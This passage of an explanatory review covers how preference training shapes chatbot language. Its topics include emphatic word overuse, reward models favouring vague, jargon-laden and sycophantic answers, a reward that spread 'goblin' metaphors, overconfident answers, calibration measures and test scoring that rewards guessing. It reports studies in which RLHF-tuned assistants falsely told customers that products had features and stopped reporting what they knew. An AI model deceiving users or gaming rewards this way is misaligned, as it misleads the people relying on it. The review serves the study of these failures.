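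Their next test compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, which have the same design, although only the chat version has been through fine-tuning and RLHF. Juzek and Ward gave both versions the human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites, and used the average entropy per word to measure how predictable each text was to the model. Lower entropy means the text was more predictable.

| Text | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
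| --- | --- | --- |
| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT's abstracts | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The two kinds of abstract were about equally predictable to the base version. ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable to the chat version, with an unpredictability score 16% lower. Something in Llama's later training therefore moved it towards ChatGPT's style, although a different company built it. This also counts against word-by-word generation as the main cause, since both versions write one token at a time and so that can't explain the difference between them. It could still explain any emphasis they share. However, the test covers everything that distinguishes ChatGPT's prose, and the 21 words are only a small part of that.

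Finally, to test whether raters like the words, they asked 201 people in India to choose between two ChatGPT versions of the same abstract, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. The participants chose the plain version slightly more often, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17). When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they chose the plain version about 58% of the time (p = 0.02). In the other pairs, they chose the version with the overused words about 52% of the time, which could also be chance in a sample this small.

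Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had learned to recognise "delve" as a sign of ChatGPT. They also blame their own materials, because ChatGPT had to work words like "surpasses" into abstracts where they didn't fit the content, which would make an abstract worse whatever raters thought of the word. So the study pointed to later training as the likely source, but did not establish which part of it was responsible or whether raters played a part.

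### What the second experiment added

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, returned to the question with a newer and smaller Llama model and better materials. They gave the base version and the finished "Instruct" version the first half of each of 9,853 abstracts and had each version write the rest. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base version's text and 124.9 times in the Instruct version's. For "nuanced", the rates were 0.6 and 51.4. The Instruct text used 814 words significantly more often than the base text did, and it used all but one of them more often than the real second halves of the abstracts did.

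Juzek and Ward list 32 words that earlier research had identified as typical of AI, and 28 of them were more common in the Instruct text. Eleven of the 32 state or stress importance, including "crucial", "pivotal", "invaluable" and "underscore".

Juzek and Ward do not say which four words did not rise, so "crucial" could be one of them. But at least seven of the eleven importance words must have risen.

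This is good evidence that training after the base stage adds emphatic words. It doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the Instruct version was also trained on example answers and for safety. Juzek and Ward argue that nobody has shown these other steps to cause overuse. Their own evidence doesn't show it, but it doesn't rule it out either.

They therefore tested raters again. They had Llama Instruct write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords, without telling it which words to use, and discarded every abstract that contained one of the original 21 words. They scored each remaining abstract by how heavily it used words that Llama Instruct favours. For 30 of the papers, they paired a high-scoring abstract with a low-scoring one of about the same length. The participants were 400 people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often recruit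 raters. After exclusions, 4,039 choices remained, and participants chose the high-scoring abstract in 52.4% of them.

The evidence for this is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant (p < 0.01). Their main test treats every choice as independent, although each participant judged up to 20 pairs and there were only 30 pairs in all. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and pairs, but the p-value they give for it compares the share with zero instead of with 50%, the relevant comparison. The standard error in that model works out at about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is about one and a half standard errors above an even split. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

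The results also varied between pairs. The high-scoring version won only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", and 54.5% otherwise. Participants may have been wary of "nuanced", as they had been of "delve", but the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards. If raters do slightly prefer such words, the reason is also unknown. Juzek and Ward suggest the raters' age, dialect, or the task itself, since someone skimming an unfamiliar text may treat an impressive word as a sign of quality.

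### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Preference training can magnify even a small preference, of two or three percentage points, enough to change how a chatbot writes.

The Bradley–Terry model links raters' choices to a reward model's scores. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B to σ(s_A − s_B), where s is an answer's score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is the logistic function.

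Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose that 1,000 pairs of answers differ only in emphasis. One answer says "Back up your files every day" and the other says "It is absolutely crucial to back up your files every day". Raters pick the emphatic answer 550 times. The best-fitting difference d satisfies σ(d) = 0.55, so

d = ln(550 / 450) ≈ 0.20

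The reward model now adds 0.20 points to an answer's score for the words "It is absolutely crucial to". If the same thing happens across many subjects, the model will also reward those words in answers on subjects that no rater saw.

The same result can arise even if the raters don't like emphasis. Suppose they always pick the more accurate answer, and the emphatic answer happens to be more accurate in 550 of the 1,000 pairs. The wins and losses are the same as before, so a reward model that can detect emphasis but can't judge accuracy will again settle on 0.20.

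Emphasis can persist even when raters reward accuracy much more. If raters choose an accurate answer over an inaccurate one 80% of the time, accuracy earns ln(80 / 20) ≈ 1.39 points, about seven times as much as emphasis. But a chatbot can add "crucial" to any answer, including one it can't make accurate.

When developers then train the chatbot on these scores, they usually penalise it for drifting too far from its starting point. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reaches the best possible balance between reward and penalty, it multiplies the original odds of an emphatic answer by e^(d/β). The table shows the result for a chatbot that initially gave emphatic answers 20% of the time.

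| Penalty β | Multiplier on the odds | Emphatic answers after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

If a chatbot starts out using emphasis 20% of the time and the penalty for departing from the original model is weak (β = 0.05), raters who choose emphasis 55% of the time can raise that share to 93%. A preference of 52.4% would raise it to 63%. These numbers are illustrative, and real training stops short of the optimum and rewards many other things. The formula shows how training text and preferences could work together. Preference training multiplies whatever tendency the model already has, so it could not produce promotional phrases in a model that had never learned them.

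### Reward models that favour vague answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether real reward models reward surface features. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They did not test emphasis, but vagueness comes close to the lack of substance that makes emphasis empty. Their example of a vague answer about exercise is that it "supports health, and enhances well-being". The specific version is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes.

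Ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, so the researchers built pairs that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add a feature, such as jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so that any general effect of rewriting would apply to both. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs, took the majority verdict, and checked how often four reward models disagreed with it.

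The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time about vagueness and jargon, which is worse than chance. Disagreement averaged 39.4% across all five features, and the published figures imply that it was below about 44% for length. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time.

A reward model would sometimes disagree with people even if it had learned their preferences perfectly. If people preferred jargon in 55% of pairs, the model would score the jargon version higher in every pair, and so would disagree with people in the other 45%. This can't explain the features with disagreement above 50%, where the reward models mostly favoured versions that people rejected.

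This may have come from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons that the reward models had learned from. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, close to the invented 55% above. In the controlled pairs, which separated jargon from other qualities, people liked it less. Across the five features, the average correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. This fits the second version of the backup example, in which raters choose an answer for one quality and the reward model learns to reward another that accompanies it.

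A reward model's strong preference can be one that people share, as with lists. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and disagreed with people in only about 15% of pairs. When only one answer in a training comparison had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. Juzek and Ward cite research on bold type and emojis that found slight preferences in the training comparisons can produce large differences in how a model formats its answers. Bold type is a visual form of emphasis, so this is one of the closer parallels to the word "crucial".

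Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial chatbots as judges, since developers increasingly use AI in place of human raters. The chatbots' preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The researchers then tried to repair the reward models by adding training pairs. They took existing comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. Each new pair consisted of the original winner and the altered loser, so the feature appeared only in the losing answer. They mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers, and continued training the models.

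The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, two features that the reward models had not favoured more than people did. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. The repair therefore works best on features that the reward model overvalues, and can increase disagreement on others. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested it only on reward models, so it is not yet known how much less vaguely a chatbot would write after training on the repaired scores.

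### Penalties for hedging

Training can also make a chatbot sound surer by removing hedges, even if it doesn't reward adding certainty markers. *Style over Substance?*, the October 2026 study of AI systems that review research papers, suggests that hedges matter more than certainty markers. For the study, Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. All six AI reviewers scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference, favouring the confident version of 40% of the papers and the cautious version of 6%. For 21% of the papers, it would have accepted only the confident version.

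The reviewers mainly marked the cautious versions down, rather than marking the confident versions up. All six scored the cautious versions below the original papers. Two scored the confident versions above the originals, two scored them below, and two showed no significant difference. But the confident versions were also closer to the originals, which had few hedges to remove. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 13.6 in the cautious versions and 0.8 in the confident ones.

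The researchers then edited hedges and certainty markers separately. The table shows the percentages of papers whose scores rose or fell after each edit. The remaining scores stayed the same.

| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add hedges to the confident version | 7 up, 23 down | 6 up, 39 down | 26 up, 40 down |
| Remove certainty markers from the confident version | 14 up, 15 down | 14 up, 23 down | 28 up, 31 down |
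| Add certainty markers to the cautious version | 7 up, 21 down | 12 up, 23 down | 22 up, 37 down |

A program made these edits using word lists and simple rules, so clumsy sentences may account for part of the drop after either kind of addition. A cautious sentence with "clearly" inserted may also seem to contradict itself. A capable model wrote the full cautious rewrites as continuous prose, so neither problem affects the comparison between them and the originals.

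It is sometimes reasonable to mark down a hedged paper, because a paper that "may" have found something claims less than one that has found it. But all six reviewers rated the evidence in the confident version more highly, even though the experiments behind each pair of versions were identical.

These systems were reviewing papers, and a reward model scoring chat answers might behave differently. If AI raters in preference training share the pattern, training would push chatbots to drop hedges more reliably than to add words like "clearly". Human raters also tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty, so replacing human raters with AI raters would not necessarily remove the pressure to drop hedges.

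### Empty rhetoric before and after RLHF

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, directly compared models before and after RLHF. Building on Harry Frankfurt's idea of speech indifferent to truth, they looked for four types of misleading language. One, empty rhetoric, is close to importance without substance. The table gives their examples and the increases they report after RLHF in three sets of test conversations: a simulated shop, a range of AI assistants giving advice, and political questions.

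| Type | Meaning | Example | Shop | Assistants | Politics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language that adds no substance | "This red car combines style, charm, and adventure that captivates everyone." | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
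| Paltering | True statements that mislead | "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns" (leaving out the high risks) | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | Assertions without evidence | "Our drone delivery system enables significant reductions in delivery time." | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

All four types became more common in all three settings. One type, weasel words, includes hedges like "may", so RLHF does not always remove cautious wording. A vague qualifier lets an assistant sound encouraging without making a definite claim, which may please a customer even if a plain statement of uncertainty would not.

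In the shop, the assistant could see product information that the customer could not. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no information listed about it. When the information was missing, the assistant claimed the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When the product lacked the feature, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

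To find out whether the model had become confused or merely careless, Liang and colleagues devised a "Bullshit Index". They asked the model a multiple-choice question about each fact and recorded p, the probability it gave to the statement being true. They also recorded y, which is 1 if the model told the customer that the statement was true and 0 if it said it was false. The index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

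where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and third, r is 0.14 and the index is 0.86, because its claims have little to do with its own estimates. A consistent liar, who denies whatever seems true, also scores near 0, since lying requires keeping track of the truth. The index has a blind spot for a model that says yes to everything, because a correlation is undefined when one of the quantities never varies.

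The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The model's multiple-choice answers remained informative, so it could still identify what was true but had mostly stopped reporting it. The share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

This is the most direct evidence that preference training can increase empty rhetoric, but it doesn't show how much ordinary RLHF increases it. The models were small Llama models that researchers had tuned for users' immediate satisfaction, in settings where an honest answer could disappoint a customer. The much smaller increases outside the shop may be a better guide to everyday conversation. Another AI model, o3-mini, did the labelling and matched the majority of human raters 70–90% of the time, but those raters agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is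 chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Empty rhetoric also seems to have done less harm than the other types. Liang and colleagues estimated how each type affected the quality of customers' decisions. Paltering and unverified claims led to clearly worse decisions, but empty rhetoric had no significant effect before or after RLHF.

Another of their experiments bears on whether the habit comes mainly from writing word by word without a plan. They told models to reason privately before answering, so that the models could work out what to say. If lack of planning were the main cause, this should have reduced empty rhetoric, but empty rhetoric consistently increased, by 20.9% for GPT-4o-mini. Revision can help when it has a specific target, as Boggia found when a second pass removed every "not X, but Y" from a draft. But a chance to think does not seem to be enough if the model has no reason to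 prefer the plainer answer. These models were from 2024 and early 2025, and models with extensive training in reasoning may respond differently.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit to a particular reward, a link outsiders rarely get to see. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors and became even more common with GPT-5.4. OpenAI had already traced GPT-4o's excessive praise partly to a training reward in 2025.

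ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, a rate about 78 times as high as in other responses. OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers with those words. This was unintentional, since the reward was meant for playfulness.

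The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As mentions of goblins became more common in training with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in training without them. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which a rewarded phrase appears more often in the model's output, developers reuse some of that output as example answers, and the next round of training strengthens the phrase. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but the example answers used to train it contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and it used those words more than GPT-5.4 did.

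This makes it harder to explain differences between base and finished models. Words that became more common in Llama Instruct could have come from example answers, and those answers could reflect habits that an earlier model learned from rewards. Measuring the effect of each training stage separately might therefore not show whether a habit began with example answers or with rewards.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction not to mention goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

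The account comes from the company itself, which has not published the underlying data. It shows how a reward for sounding helpful or engaging could have spread "crucial" to answers on every subject, but it is not evidence that this happened. Mentions of goblins were also unusually easy to trace because they are rare in ordinary answers and were concentrated in one personality, whereas people used "crucial" constantly before chatbots existed, often with good reason. To trace "crucial", researchers would need the reward scores for otherwise identical answers with and without the word, and a record of how often the model used it at each stage of training.

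## Why do models state doubtful answers with confidence?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Each reply looks like a fact on its own, so a user would have to ask more than once to notice that the model had no settled answer.

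A model's confidence can mean the probability its network gives to an answer, the percentage it gives when asked how sure it is, or how certain its wording sounds. These can differ. A doubtful answer may sound certain because the network's probability is too high, or because the probability is low but the wording doesn't reflect it.

### Measuring each one

A model's internal probability for an answer is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) let a model reason about a question, added the words "So, the answer is", and recorded the probability of each option as the next token. They then rescaled these probabilities to add up to one. If the model gives 0.30 to A, 0.10 to B and 0.05 each to C and D, A's rescaled probability is 0.60.

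This doesn't work well for free text, because "1712" and "in the year 1712" are the same answer in different tokens. Researchers instead ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. The three birthdays are a small example of this method.

Researchers get a model's stated confidence by asking it for a percentage. This is often the only figure available, since many commercial systems don't reveal their token probabilities. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons of stated and token-based confidence found both agreement and gaps.

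Confidence expressed in wording takes the most work to measure. A person or another model has to find the hedges in an answer and rate how much confidence each one expresses. The ratings can be based on how decisive readers think a phrase sounds, or on the answering model's usual level of confidence when it uses the phrase.

### Expected calibration error

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into groups, or bins, by confidence. They then average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

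ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

N is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. Here is the calculation for ten invented answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 60% | 35 points | 17.5 |
| 75% | right, right, wrong | 67% | 8.3 points | 2.5 |
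| 55% | right, wrong | 50% | 5 points | 1.0 |

The last column adds up to 21 points, so the ECE is 0.21. If one of the wrong answers in the top row had been right, the ECE would have been 0.11, so a useful estimate needs far more than ten answers.

Ozaki and colleagues tested nine open models on about 21,500 questions and found that all nine were overconfident. They grouped answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The ECE of the models' internal probabilities ranged from 0.12 for Llama 3.3 to 0.42 for Nemotron. Nemotron answered 51% of the questions correctly, so if it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 93%. These probabilities were measured after the model had written out its reasoning. A model that has just argued for answer B will probably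 give B a high probability even if the argument was poor, so the figures may overstate its confidence before it reasoned.

Llama 3.3 had the lowest ECE of the nine models but got only 38% of the questions right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which one training method left a model with an ECE of 0.005 and an accuracy of zero. When every answer is wrong, the ECE equals the average confidence, so this model reported almost no confidence in its answers.

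Unlike ECE, a measure called AUROC shows whether confidence helps to pick out the errors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The six right and four wrong answers in the table form 24 pairs, and the right answer has higher confidence in 12.5 of them, so the AUROC is 0.52. Subtracting 21 points from every percentage would make this model's average confidence match its accuracy, but a user would still have almost no idea which answers to check.

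### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to the first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by seeing it in the training text. In their idealised setting, the share of facts that appear there exactly once indicates how many the model has never seen. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

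A model that states doubtful answers with confidence could still have sensible internal probabilities. A calibrated base model with no information about a person's birthday would give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. It would still state one of those dates without hedging if its training text usually presents birthdays that way. People who don't know someone's birthday rarely write about it, so the web probably contains far more plain statements of birthdays than admissions of not knowing them.

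Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, so guessing is always a better strategy than saying "I don't know".

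A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score from answering is

p − L(1 − p)

Declining still scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if p > L/(1 + L). To make the model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds some threshold t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% require penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 for the 75% threshold.) With a penalty of 3, the expected score is −0.6 for an answer that is 60% likely to be right and 0.6 for one that is 90% likely to be right. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 to grade systems that answer from a collection of documents, so answering has a positive expected score only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be right.

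Most popular tests have no such penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten, including the coding test SWE-bench and the science test GPQA, and found that only WildBench could give credit for "I don't know". Even WildBench could give it less credit than a fair answer containing a fabrication. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the argument is strongest for multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess has a real chance of being right. In a test with open answers, the model needs some relevant information for a guess to be worthwhile.

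Results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how the scoring rule can change a ranking. The first three rows of the table come from OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate*. The other rows give the scores after applying the penalties to those figures, in points per 100 questions.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
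| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. It scores much lower with either penalty. But a model that declined every question would score 0 and beat both, so gpt-5-thinking-mini also answered too often for a user who minds errors.

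Neither model had been told about these penalties. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the research published in *Nature*, tested models that were told the scoring. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were given 4,326 SimpleQA questions and told how much credit "I don't know" would earn, which creates the same incentives as a penalty. The models declined more often as the credit rose, but at credit levels equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

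They also tried a simple check, in which the model answered twice and declined if its two answers were inconsistent. When the question didn't mention the scoring, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who judged models by accuracy would have had a reason to reject it. When the scoring was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

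This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not that they caused the models' overconfidence. Test scores are often not the reward a model trains on. Kalai and colleagues argue that the scores still influence the model because developers use them to choose data, methods and finished models. That is plausible, but the link is indirect.

The argument also applies more to whether a model answers than to how the answer sounds. A multiple-choice test records only the letter, and a coding test runs only the code. Neither rewards a model for writing "clearly" instead of "probably", but human raters see the wording.

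### Raters who dislike doubt

Two studies suggest that preference training discourages models from expressing uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the people whose choices supply the training data were biased against answers that express uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias in reward models, which favoured high stated confidence whatever the quality of the answer. It also found that RLHF tended to make models overstate their confidence when they put it into words.

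Raters could prefer confident answers without being careless. If a model's answers are right 80% of the time, a rater who checks every fact will find a hedge unnecessary four times out of five. A rater who can't check may find "1712" more useful than "perhaps 1712, but I'm not sure".

In 2026, *Style over Substance?* reported that AI reviewing systems also gave lower scores to cautious versions of research papers. But this bias doesn't extend to every cautious phrase, since weasel words became more common after RLHF in Liang and colleagues' tests.

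### Do hedges reflect a model's own confidence?

A chatbot that does hedge might use hedges differently from how people do. For example, it might write "perhaps" when its confidence in an answer is 90%. Readers could still learn to interpret the word if the model used it consistently.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions, and asked them to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each sentence in an answer, they sampled further answers to the same question and had another model judge how many contradicted it. The model's internal confidence in the sentence was

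1 − (number of contradicting answers / number of further answers)

If 3 of 20 further answers contradict "The engine dates from 1712", the confidence is 0.85. Averaging this score over every sentence in which a model writes "I think" gives the model's typical confidence for that phrase. Liu and Cohan treated sentences with no hedge as a separate category.

The average internal confidence for each hedge was fairly stable within one set of questions but less so across sets. For GPT-5, that average differed from the confidence in individual new sentences by 11 points on the same set and 26 points on a different one. For most models, a given hedge also went with higher internal confidence on sets where the model was more accurate. A reader who learned what "likely" meant in answers about popular films could therefore be misled by the word in answers about medicine.

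The models also barely distinguished one hedge from another. The standard deviation of the averages within a set was typically only 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model, or about 6 to 23 points if the mean were 80%. The models' confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1, so the small spread wasn't due to their being equally sure of everything.

The order of the hedges looks more consistent. If "probably" went with more confidence than "perhaps" on one set, it often did on another, though much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. The table shows the average rank correlation between sets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

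| Model | Including sentences with no hedge | Hedges only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Readers can often learn something from whether a model hedges, but for most of these models they can learn little from which hedge it uses. Newer models did not always do better. Even with unhedged sentences included, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least consistent order of the 13 models, at 0.32.

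Liu and Cohan measure a model's confidence by how well its answer agrees with its other answers, not with the facts. A model that gives the same false birthday every time counts as confident, so stating that date in plain wording would count as consistent. Their results therefore show whether the wording reflects the model's internal state, and even a good result would not have meant that the answers were reliable.

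The hedges that models use while reasoning can be even more misleading. Ozaki and colleagues looked for phrases that predicted a model's confidence in its final answer. For a version of Qwen trained to reason, "maybe" and "perhaps" were among the phrases that predicted high confidence, while "double check" and "make mistake" predicted lower confidence. These are statistical associations, and a word in a long chain of reasoning may refer to an option that the model later rejects. Still, a reader who sees "perhaps" several times in the reasoning shouldn't assume that the model gives its final answer a low probability.

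### What a stated percentage predicts

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked whether a model's stated confidence is an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, either from 0 to 100 or on a ten-step scale with labels. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or withdraw it and say "I don't know". The model had no information about this choice when it gave the rating.

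If the rating estimates the chance of being right, it should predict the later choice about as well as it predicts correctness. Kumaran compared the rating's AUROC for the two predictions, and did the same for the internal probabilities of the answer tokens. The main comparison used GPT-4o, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 without its reasoning mode. Each model took two multiple-choice tests, which gave eight combinations of model and test. One test was a version of SimpleQA, and the other was MMLU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge.

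| Measure of confidence | AUROC for right against wrong answers | Median advantage in predicting the later choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 |
| Ten-step rating | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |

The ratings were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting whether the model would keep its answer. The token probabilities predicted both about equally well. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave a rating of 100 more than 98% of the time, so Kumaran left that result out of the median for the 0–100 scale.

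The difference in prediction could have a trivial explanation. If a model withdraws every answer it would rate below 60, the rating will predict withdrawal perfectly, however well it tracks the truth. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that the token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted withdrawal but was close to chance at predicting correctness. So part of a stated percentage reflects whether the model will keep its answer and carries almost no information about whether the answer is right.

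This tendency to keep answers also varied much more between models than accuracy did. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy ranged from 29% to 49%, while the share of answers withdrawn ranged from 6% to 83%. Kumaran reports the same pattern in four reasoning models, on tests that included very difficult open questions. Changing Gemma 4's internal activity along a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often it withdrew answers, which suggests that its stated confidence and its decision to withdraw an answer depend on a common internal state.

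People can also express confidence to show commitment to a claim rather than how probable they think it is. One sociologist told Hyland that he wanted to "be behind" his claims even when he was uncertain. But a user who reads "95% sure" will usually take it as a probability, and nothing in the model's wording indicates that it may be something else.

### "The Polite Liar"

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that preference training makes it almost unavoidable that models state doubtful answers with confidence. Raters reward answers that seem helpful, complete and polished, and mark down those that admit ignorance. In DeVilling's view, nothing in the reward pushes the model towards true answers. The paper concludes that such a model meets Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit even without intentions, because the process that produces its claims takes no account of whether they are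 true.

The claim that truth has no influence on the reward is too strong, because raters recognise some falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that preference training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers. DeVilling's account fits better where raters can't easily check an answer, such as an obscure birthday or a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. Preference training can't be the only cause, since a base model can state a false birthday without hedging before any rater has seen its answers.

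In one of DeVilling's examples, a chatbot gave the current time in Tokyo as 3:47 pm. When the user pointed out that it had no access to real-time data, the chatbot apologised and agreed. DeVilling takes this to show that the model admits its limits only when challenged. But a model that gives in to every challenge would also apologise for a correct answer, so the apology alone is weak evidence that the model had any information about its error.

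Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested whether models give in more readily when they are wrong than when they are right. They chose questions that a model answered the same way each time. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer where the model had been right, and for the right answer where it had been wrong. Of seven models, only the two GPT-6 models gave in much more readily when they were wrong. This is only indirect evidence that they had information about their own errors, because the user proposed the right answer, and a model may recognise a right answer that it failed to produce.

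Token probabilities are more direct evidence because the model produces them before anyone challenges it. In Kumaran's tests, they separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in every case. The models also withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones in all eight combinations, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Liang and colleagues had found that a model's multiple-choice answers stayed informative after RLHF, although what it told customers no longer matched them. So DeVilling's charge of indifference applies better to these models' statements than to the information they contain.

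He makes a similar distinction when he argues that good calibration isn't enough. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 70% in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. Its calibration error is zero. But if it writes "The answer is X" every time, a user who believes it will be misled 15 times, with no warning from the wording.

Better wording would help in that case, but it can't convey more than the model's probabilities contain. At an AUROC of 0.70, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen wrong answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one 30% of the time, so a chatbot that worded its confidence perfectly would still sound surer of many wrong answers than of many right ones.

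## Do people trust an answer more because it sounds sure?

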